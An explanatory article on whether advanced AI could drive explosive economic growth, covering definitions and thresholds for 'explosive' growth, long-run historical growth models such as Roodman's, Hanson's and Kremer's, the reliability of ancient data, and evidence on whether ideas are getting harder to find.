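# Explosive economic growth from advanced AI: the case for it and the bottleneck objections

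## What would count as explosive growth?

Explosive economic growth means the world economy growing by about 30% a year, roughly ten times faster than today. Economists and AI researchers use the term mainly for a possible effect of artificial intelligence. If machines could do most of the work that people now do, several standard models of growth predict an acceleration this large. Sceptics answer that growth would stay far lower because the economy would soon run short of things machines cannot quickly supply, such as copper, electricity, building permits, customers and work that only people can do.

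Both sides usually argue about gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the same measure for one country. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts GWP growth since 1900 at about 3% a year. He describes GWP as the number of people times their average income or, equivalently, as everything produced, with each thing weighted by its value. So GWP can double because there are twice as many people, because people make twice as much, or because what they make is twice as good.

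### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds, which makes large rates hard to picture. Output that grows at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

An economy growing at 3% a year is a third larger after a decade, while one growing at 30% is nearly fourteen times larger. Davidson illustrates the difference with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

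Every row of the table describes exponential growth, in which the percentage rate stays the same and each doubling takes as long as the last. In superexponential growth, the rate rises and the doublings get shorter. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth in which the rate rises so steeply with the size of the economy that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on, halving each time. Any number of doublings then takes less than 40 years in total, so the curve exceeds every finite size before year 40.

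Superexponential growth need not reach infinity in finite time. If successive doublings take 20 years, then 10, then 6.7, then 5 (20 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the sum of the doubling times has no upper limit, so output is finite at every date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves the general point for models of AI progress. A quantity A that grows by kA^r per unit of time reaches infinity in finite time for any r above 1, but one that grows by A log(A) stays finite at every date, even though it eventually outgrows every exponential. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since something the model leaves out would become dominant first.

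The terms "exponential" and "superexponential" describe whether the growth rate is constant or rising, not how high it is. An economy growing at a steady 30% a year is growing exponentially, and fast enough to count as explosive. If an economy's growth rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% over a thousand years, its growth would be superexponential, but the people living in it would not notice the acceleration.

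A level effect is a one-time increase in output, while a growth effect raises the rate at which output grows from then on. If an economy is growing at 3% a year and a new canal makes it 10% more productive, growth rises to about 13% for one year, then returns to 3%. Better research methods that raise growth from 3% to 4% also leave the economy about 10% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. After fifty years, the canal still adds 10% to output, but the research methods add 62%.

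### Inputs and output

Economists describe how an economy turns inputs into output with a production function. For a bakery, this would be a formula that takes the number of ovens and the hours the bakers work and gives the number of loaves. A common version for whole economies is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, L is labour (the bakers' hours) and K is capital (ovens, mixers, the delivery van). The exponent α sets how much capital matters. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments by two researchers at the institute Epoch AI, give capital an exponent of 0.3 and labour 0.7 in one of their models.

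A is total factor productivity (TFP). If the bakers find a schedule that gets 10% more loaves from the same ovens and hours, TFP has risen by 10%. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that capital and labour don't account for. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%. With the exponents above, capital accounts for 0.9 points of the output growth and labour for 0.7. The other 1.4 points are TFP growth, which economists usually read as better technology, though it also includes everything else they failed to measure.

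Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs increase in the same proportion. Adding a second bakery with the same equipment and staff as the first doubles the number of loaves, which means returns are constant. But both bakeries can use an improved baking schedule that was invented only once. Doubling the ovens, the bakers and the productivity of the method quadruples output. Returns are therefore increasing when technology counts as an input, and much of the case for explosive growth depends on this.

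Whether increasing returns make growth accelerate depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that an economy can get more of them by investing its output. Ovens are accumulable because a bakery can buy more out of its profits, but bakers are not, because hiring one from a rival doesn't give the country more workers. This limits growth through investment. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 23%, and so raises investment by 23% if people save a constant share. Wear and tear doubles, so eventually all new investment goes into replacing old machines, and growth from capital alone stops. Davidson uses laptops as an example. Another billion good laptops would raise world output today, but after ten billion the next billion would add little, because each one needs a person to use it. An AI system that could do whatever a person can do with a laptop would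 remove that limit.

The last term, the elasticity of substitution (σ), measures how easily machines can replace people. If an hour of a baker's work becomes 1% more expensive relative to an hour of machine time, the bakery raises its ratio of machines to bakers by σ percent. σ is very high for gas and electric ovens, which replace each other almost perfectly, and close to zero for ovens and dough.

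Small differences in σ can greatly change how much output grows. Growth economists often use the formula Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ, which gives machines and labour equal weight. If an economy starts with one unit of each and machines increase a hundredfold while labour stays constant, output rises thirtyfold when σ is 2, tenfold when σ is 1, and 1.98-fold when σ is 0.5. In the last case, output can never more than double, however many machines are added, because the scarce input sets a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), draws the same distinction, with capital accumulation able to drive growth by itself when σ is above 1 but not when it is below 1.

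### The thresholds in use

Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth of 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used a range of 20–30%. Erdil and Besiroglu instead count growth as explosive if GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has used nearly the same rule in two public bets that run to 2043. The economist Bryan Caplan, his opponent in one of them, published the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023).

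A newer rule comes from an August 2026 bet between the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and others. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest quarterly level on record as of one year earlier. The figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate if the increase is between 14.5% and 15.5%. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

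| Rule | Output measured | Rise required | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | World, total | 30% a year | Sustained |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World, total | Over 30% above the previous peak | One year is enough |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | United States, per person | 15% above the peak as of a year earlier | One quarter is enough |

Looser usage is common. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, call GDP growth of 15% a year "extreme". OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects predictions from people in or near the industry, ranging from 10–15% a year to 100%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's test of how abrupt a takeoff is. He calls it "slow" if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years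 requires 19% growth a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean growth six times as fast as today's.

People who argue about explosive growth sometimes confuse these numbers. In explaining his bet against Barnett, Caplan asks how GWP is "supposed to more than double in a year" when permits take a decade. That would be growth of over 100%, but Barnett needs only 30% to win.

**Why measure from the peak.** An economy that shrinks from 100 to 80 and then recovers to 104 in a year has grown by 30% that year, but it is only 4% larger than before the slump. A rule based on yearly growth would count this as explosive, while measuring from the previous peak avoids that mistake. Real recoveries have shown the same pattern on a smaller scale. US output rose by 12.9% in 1936, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product*, but *Real Gross Domestic Product*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's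 data service FRED, puts output that year less than half a percent above its 1929 level. FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* shows US output per person rising by 5.8% in 2021, after the Covid recession, but it had fallen by 2.6% the year before, so it was only 3% above its 2019 level.

A national growth threshold is easier to cross than a global one. If a country that makes a quarter of the world's output grew by 15% while everyone else grew by 3%, gross world product (GWP) would rise by 6%. For GWP to rise by 30% with everyone else still at 3%, that country would have to grow by 111%. So the fast-growth side could win the 2026 bet even if world growth were well short of explosive. It could also lose the bet during a boom in Asia.

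Explosive growth can be measured in total output or output per person. Motahar (2025), in *U.S. Economic Growth*, gives average US growth from 1947 to 2025 as 3.10% a year in total and 1.96% per person. Population growth accounts for the difference, which was more than a third of all growth over that period but hardly matters next to a threshold of 15% or 30%. US output per person in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.8% higher than a year before, according to FRED.

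### Hard cases

Suppose AI takes over a large share of office work within twelve months, GWP grows by 35% that year, and growth then returns to 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu would count this one-time jump, known as a level effect, as explosive growth. They include such jumps deliberately, because one of their arguments for explosive growth is that fast automation could cause one, even if it is temporary. Davidson's definition excludes it because it requires 30% growth every year. After ten years, the economy with the single jump would be about 1.8 times its original size, while one that sustained 30% growth would be almost 14 times its original size.

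The US has already had a surge like this without AI. Dividing FRED's output figures by those in FRED's *Population* shows output per person rising by 16.6% in 1941, 17.6% in 1942 and 15.4% in 1943, each time from a record high. On annual figures, that growth would have met the 2026 bet's 15% rule three years running. Measuring from the previous peak did not exclude these years, because output had passed its 1929 level well before 1941, while a good part of the now larger labour force was still out of work. The surge did not last. Total output in 1947 was 13% below its 1944 level, though still 50% above that of 1940. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, argues that the mass production of ships and aircraft had little relevance for the postwar economy. Since a mobilisation can meet the 15% rule as readily as a technological break, anyone who sees it met should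 look at the following years before drawing conclusions. The 30% rules are safer, since annual growth in total US output peaked at 18.9% even in wartime.

A small country growing at 30% is an easier case. If it makes 1% of world output, it lifts world growth from 3% to about 3.3%, which doesn't qualify under any rule in the table. The source of its growth is also a good reason to leave it out. Davidson explains that economists commonly split world growth into growth at the technological frontier, catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth. A small country can grow very fast by importing machines and methods that others have already developed, or by striking oil, but the world as a whole has no one to catch up with.

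The most awkward case is output that people never consume. If automated factories spent ten years building only more automated factories, GDP would include all of them, because new factories are investment, and investment is part of output. Even factories that only replaced worn-out ones would count, because the World Bank's definition, reproduced in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States*, adds up the value added by all resident producers without deducting for machines wearing out. Something similar is already happening on a small scale. The IMF (2026) points out that GDP counts the huge capital outlays on AI immediately, whatever comes of them later.

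The war is again the nearest precedent. An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, estimates that 40% of the US labour force was then producing neither consumer goods nor the equipment to make them, and calls the prosperity of those years spurious. Growth in the desert would be spurious in the same sense. It would still count under every rule in the table, because they all measure production. Production is the right measure of how fast machines could expand an economy, but not of living standards, and Davidson warns that explosive growth would not necessarily be good. A test of living standards would have to use consumption per person, which can move quite differently from output. Between 1929 and 1932, US output per person fell by 27% and consumption per person by 18%, according to the official table *Selected Per Capita Income and Product Items*.

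Barnett can also win one of his two bets on a physical measure, if the world's primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. The desert factories could meet this condition whatever price statisticians put on their output.

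## Did world economic growth speed up over the long run of history?

World output now doubles in about twenty years, while for most of recorded history a doubling took centuries. Researchers agree that growth rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution but disagree about what came before. Some think growth had been speeding up for ten thousand years or more, because larger economies grow faster. Others think it stayed slow until then and jumped. A long-running acceleration could continue into explosive growth, whereas a single jump gives much less reason to expect another.

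Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put together estimates of GWP from prehistory to 2019. They imply these growth rates, with output in 1990 dollars:

| Period | GWP at the end ($ billion) | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 2 | 0.005% | 15,000 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 22 | 0.06% | 1,200 |
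| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 78 | 0.13% | 550 |
| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17% | 420 |
| 1500–1820 | 741 | 0.31% | 220 |
| 1820–1913 | 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 73,640 | 3.4% | 21 |

The growth rate did not rise in every period. It fell by two-thirds in the first millennium CE, and since 1973 it has been lower than in the postwar boom.

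### The hyperbolic equation

The simplest equation for growth that rises with size is

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

The left side is the yearly increase in output Y. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, a × Y^b, so b sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If b is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. All the doublings together take twice as long as the first, so if the first takes 1,000 years, output reaches infinity after 2,000.

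A smaller b only postpones it. With b at 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so a first doubling of 1,000 years puts infinity about 3,400 years away. The solution of the equation is

Y = [a × b × (T − t)]^(−1/b)

where t is the year and T is the year of infinity. The time left at any moment is 1 divided by b times the current growth rate. An economy growing at 3% would have 33 years left if b were 1, and 67 if b were 0.5.

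### The doomsday forecast of 1960

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. They published the result in the journal *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, give the fitted formula:

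population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is almost exactly the case where b is 1. For 1900 it gives 1.48 billion people, against 1.56 billion in Roodman's data.

Von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026 has now passed, with just over 8 billion people alive. The population biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. But even moving the date five and a half years later, with the rest of the formula unchanged, gives nearly 14 billion people for 2019, when there were 7.6 billion. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek argument that people should act on population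 growth before finite resources curbed it.

Accounts differ on when the formula stopped fitting. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues say the divergence was evident from the late 1970s, while a historian whom Gibbs interviewed puts it around 1993. Roodman's population figures show why both dates are reasonable. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, but actual population growth peaked in 1968 and fell below the formula's rate around 1974. By then there were more people than the formula predicted (4.07 billion in 1975, against 3.59 billion), and the formula's total did not catch up until 1993. So for almost two decades the total still looked consistent with the forecast, even though the growth rate was no longer rising. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to the list in his *Papers on World Population*.

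### Roodman's model of world output

Output has kept growing better than population has. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of his study, notes that growth in total economic activity has slackened less. His model of GWP adds wear and random shocks to the hyperbolic equation:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the hyperbolic equation again, with s and B in place of a and b. The second is a steady loss, since δ turns out to be slightly negative. In the last term, dW is a random step at every instant, and σ sets the size of the steps. In this model, a shock that shrinks the economy, such as a plague, also lowers its later growth rate, so an unlucky century can delay the take-off by much more than a century. Because time is continuous, the model can handle uneven gaps in the data, from 5,000 years between the first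 two observations to nine years between the last two.

Roodman chose this form partly because it has an exact solution. He concedes that B controls both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, so the model's estimate of how random history was may be wrong.

Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one per decade after 1950, and gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. It estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that a doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 47%. Roodman also tested plain exponential growth, which fitted so much worse that he could reject it at any usual level of confidence. When he simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the 10,000 BCE starting point, actual history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

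Starting from 2019, half the simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median date is 16 years either way, and the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69. By the rule for the time remaining, growth would pass 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, around 2041, about six years before infinity. Using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves the median to 2073. If the data start in 1 million BCE, the median is 2041 with ten-yearly recent figures and 2060 with annual ones.

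Roodman also checked whether errors in the early data could explain the result. In one check, he multiplied the oldest figures by about 2.7 and later ones by progressively less. In another, he divided them by the same amounts. The median year stayed between 2043 and 2050. But each check moves all the early figures in the same direction, so it is a weak test for errors that would change when ancient growth was faster or slower.

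The close match with history is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Roodman had fitted the model to that same history. As a harder test, he fitted the model only to the data before each date and then simulated the next period. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations based on data through 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the fast growth just before. If the model were right, three given observations in a row would all be above the 90th percentile only one time in a thousand. From 1960 on, output is lower than the model predicts. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century probably broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

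For an economy of 2019's size, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the actual 2019 rate of 2.9%. This overestimate is much of the reason the projected date for infinite output is as early as 2047. Keeping B at 0.55 but starting from the actual rate moves that date to around 2080.

Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast. He thinks growth could surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy took off and then crashed. He thinks the usual forecast, in which world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less, understates the chance of a surge or a collapse. The evidence supports this view better than it supports a date for infinite output, which is a much stronger claim.

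### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier described the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, calls them modes, and finds that each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
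| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

These figures come from the version Hanson prefers, which lets a new mode replace the old one either suddenly or gradually. Farming displaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry has taken over slowly, partly because better farming freed workers for industry while industrial technology improved farming. He uses this slow transition to explain why the world economy was still doubling only about every 15 years when he revised the paper in 2000.

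Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, while the best simple hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. However, his model ought to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. It has also predicted growth since 2000 poorly. World growth should have been climbing towards 11.6% a year, which would double output every 6.3 years, but output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. A simpler version that adds up four exponentials has industry doubling every 15 years, which is closer, but it needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time that Hanson finds hard to interpret.

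If the next jump is as large as earlier ones, Hanson's preferred version implies an economy that doubles every one to three weeks. The simpler version gives a doubling time of between 18 days and four years. To estimate when the jump might come, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would multiply output by as much as some earlier mode had. The preferred version gives 1976 or 1996, and the simpler one gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if he includes the growth of animal brains as a mode. None of these dates deserves much confidence, because they are based on so few past transitions.

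### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so researchers estimate it by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per person. Roodman got his figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE by multiplying 4 million people by $400 a year. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. Roodman's population figures from then until 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who conceded, half-jokingly, that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

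The income figures are even less reliable. Maddison gives world averages for 1 CE and 1000, then nothing until 1500. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population, so in his data it falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death. Historians, however, think average income in Europe rose after the plague.

Hanson used a different series, by the economist Brad DeLong, who applied the relation between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to the previous million years. By DeLong's method, income per person rose from $404 to $494 in the first millennium CE, but Maddison's later estimates show it falling from $467 to $453. For 750,000 BCE, Hanson took a population of half a million from a 1984 paper, but Roodman got 9.65 million by multiplying that paper's own figures for land area and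 population density.

Published estimates of ancient population often agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) finds that estimates for 1 CE lie within about 30% of their average. The climate-modelling database that Roodman used for his error margins gives a margin of ±75% for that year and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

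Errors of this size can create or remove an apparent acceleration. In Roodman's data, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500, so population growth averaged 0.037% a year before 1 CE and 0.064% afterwards. If the population in 1 CE was actually 250 million, the rates are 0.041% and 0.037%, and growth slowed instead.

A curve fitted to such data may also reproduce the assumptions of their compilers. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced the sources of a widely used population series that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. As far as he could tell, all its figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

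### Steady acceleration or a few jumps?

Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming. He also looked at recent archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not analysed before. He found very little support for the idea, and the datasets with the best evidence behind them were weakly in tension with it. He concluded that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well, but he stresses that very little is known about growth before modern times.

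In a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate is strictly proportional to the size of the economy, which means b equals 1. Roodman replied that any b above 0 makes growth accelerate and output reach infinity in finite time, and his own estimate of b is 0.55. Another commenter agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration, but defended the accelerating curve because it has fewer parameters than a series of three exponentials and fits the period since 1500, where the data are best, much better.

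The second argument is persuasive against an abrupt jump from one constant growth rate to another, because growth rose in stages from 0.3% a year before 1820 to almost 5% after 1950. It is less persuasive against a single transition spread over several centuries, in which growth would also rise for a long time and then level off, as it has since 1973.

Nielsen's analysis gives another reason for caution about extending these curves. He finds that population followed three separate hyperbolas, from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 CE and from 1400 to 1950, with a marked slowdown between the first two. By his numbers, someone who fitted the first curve in 500 BCE would have predicted an infinite population shortly after 100 CE, and would have been as wrong as von Foerster. The ancient data are too poor to establish either this slowdown or an unbroken acceleration.

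*A note on historical economic growth*, from a Cold Takes series arguing that this could be the most important century in history, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The fit does seem ambiguous, because the figures before 1500 can't distinguish the two accounts, and those after 1500 contain only one great acceleration, which isn't enough to show whether accelerations follow a rule.

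If the growth rate rises steadily with the size of the world economy, the slow decades since 1973 are a departure from the trend, and a return to it would bring explosive growth within this century. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain the slowdown and give a reason to think it will end.

If growth comes in jumps, the natural forecast is that the present rate will continue until the next jump. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that growth might be slower than on an accelerating curve for a while, but that a new mode could be substantially faster. It would be hard to see a new mode coming from world growth figures, because, as Hanson suggests, it may exist on a small scale long before it affects the total. A sector that makes up 1% of world output and doubles every year adds only about one percentage point to world growth. Three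 years later, if the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year, the sector makes up about 7% of output and adds about seven points.

The Industrial Revolution may also have been a one-time jump in growth. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with the statistician Shalizi that the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and thinks people may never again see such profound change happen so quickly. If the jump was unique, there is no long-run trend of accelerating growth to extend, and the argument for explosive growth has to rest on what AI could do to production.

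## Why did growth speed up, and why did it stop?

One explanation of the long acceleration is a feedback loop between people and ideas. More people find more ideas, better ideas raise the food supply, and more food keeps more people alive. The loop ended when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers could restore it, since an economy can build more of them whenever it has output to invest. But history supports this conclusion only if the loop caused the acceleration.

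### The feedback between people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the explanation into a short model of a farming economy:

Y = A × P^(1−m) × T^m

Y is output, A is technology, P is population and T is land. The exponent m measures how much output depends on land. Land is fixed, so twice as many people on the same fields grow less than twice as much food. For a given A, income per person is inversely proportional to P^m.

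Kremer's next assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows when people have more than a certain income and shrinks when they have less. A better plough makes everyone richer for a while, but then more children survive, until income per person is back where it began. For that to happen, P^m has to rise in step with A, so

growth rate of P = growth rate of A ÷ m

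Kremer considers one third a generous value for m. With that value, if a new plough raises output by 10%, the population eventually grows by 33% and income per person returns to its earlier level.

The last assumption concerns inventors. Any number of people can use the same idea, so an invention costs no more to make for a million of them than for a thousand. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, then

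growth rate of A = g × P

where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two equations gives

growth rate of P = (g ÷ m) × P

A population twice as large therefore has twice the growth rate, which produces the hyperbolic curve that von Foerster fitted in 1960 without any economic theory. Populous countries don't necessarily grow faster than small ones, because ideas cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it could use technologies invented by at least as many people.

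In world population data from 1 million BCE to 1990, Kremer found that each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. He took most of the ancient figures from the same atlas as Roodman, so this result is only as reliable as the atlas. He also considered whether technological progress might have sped up as technology improved, regardless of population. To match the historical pattern, each doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by about eight. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate.

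### Lands cut off by the sea

A better test uses regions that had no contact with one another. When the ice caps melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If all of them began with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the largest had the most inventors and should have been the most advanced when Columbus sailed. Kremer compared their populations around 1500 with what his model predicts:

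| Region | Land (million km²) | People (million) | People per km² | Predicted per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology was. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and fire-making, and the people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the ranking by technology would match the ranking by size by chance one time in 24 for four regions, and one time in 120 for five.

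Five regions are a very small sample, and they differ in more than size. A larger landmass also has more plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors didn't matter. The model's numerical predictions fit less well than its ranking. To match the Old World, Kremer had to make growth respond to population about six times as strongly as in his world data, and even then the model predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas. He suggests that the starting population may be too low, and that Africa south of the Sahara perhaps shouldn't count as part of the Old World.

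The Tasmanians also lost skills, including how to make bone tools, which can't happen in a model where technology only accumulates. Kremer thinks such losses matter for a few very small populations but not for the world as a whole. Henrich (2004) instead applies a model of cultural evolution to the Tasmanian case. If small groups fall behind partly because they forget things, the ranking is weaker evidence that larger populations invent more.

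### The demographic transition

The Malthusian part of the model assumes that population catches up with every improvement in technology. In a fuller version, Kremer lets population respond gradually. Technology keeps accelerating, but population can only grow so fast, so income per person eventually starts to rise. Rising income increases the number of surviving children when people are poor, but reduces it once they are richer, because parents' time becomes more valuable, especially women's, and because parents spend more on each child's education. The model therefore predicts that growth will eventually stop accelerating, without famine or collapse.

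Economists call this change the demographic transition. Davidson estimates that the feedback broke in about 1880, but world population growth didn't peak until the 1960s, at about 2% a year. The dates differ because birth rates fell first in the rich countries that produced most new technology. After that, extra output in those countries raised living standards rather than the number of workers, so labour was no longer an accumulable input.

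### Why growth became steady

The transition alone doesn't explain why growth stopped accelerating. The world has about six times as many people as in 1875, so by Kremer's simple equation technology should be improving six times as fast. Yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Semi-endogenous growth models explain this by assuming that ideas get harder to find:

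growth rate of A = a × S ÷ A^β

S is research effort, a is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. For the growth rate to stay constant, S has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so

growth rate of A = growth rate of S ÷ β

If technology grows faster than this rate, research gets harder more quickly than research effort rises, so growth slows toward that rate. The reverse happens if technology grows more slowly.

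Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured both sides of the equation for the United States. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell somewhat. Growth per unit of research effort therefore fell 41-fold, or by half every 13 years. With their estimate of 3.4 for β and research effort rising by 4.3% a year, the equation gives TFP growth of about 1.3%. If effort then stopped rising, growth would halve in about 23 years and fall to a quarter of its initial rate after 68. Davidson therefore thinks stagnation is also plausible this century, as slower population growth limits the supply of researchers.

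It is less clear whether the same numbers explain the earlier acceleration. When the model includes research getting harder, population growth is proportional to P^(1−mβ), so it accelerates only if m × β is below 1. If β is 3.4 and m is one third, the exponent is −0.13 and growth would have slowed as population rose. If m is 0.1, a value Kremer uses when he adds capital to the model, the exponent is 0.66 and growth accelerates. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports the same weakness, since estimating a key parameter from more recent data can remove the hyperbolic growth.

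The answer also depends on what counts as research. Kremer got a β of only 0.6 by assuming that population growth of 1% a year produces 2% growth in technology. Bloom and colleagues counted spending on research and other intellectual property, including software and films, and divided it by the earnings of college-educated men. This spending grew much faster than population. If some of the increase came from tinkering that had simply moved from workshops into laboratories, their β is too high.

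### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies in case the national figures were misleading. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. But cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and cotton breeding also became more productive on one of two measures.

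Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. It argues that chips had become 32 million times as dense and each new doubling added far more transistors than the early ones, so it isn't surprising that each one took more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The distinction hardly matters for explosive growth, which is also measured as a percentage rate, such as 30% a year.

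Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues make a more serious objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026). They matched patents to all US firms with employees and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s it got 4.8% more. Firms whose patents grew faster also raised their productivity faster, and this link didn't weaken. The decline was in the growth that patents don't account for.

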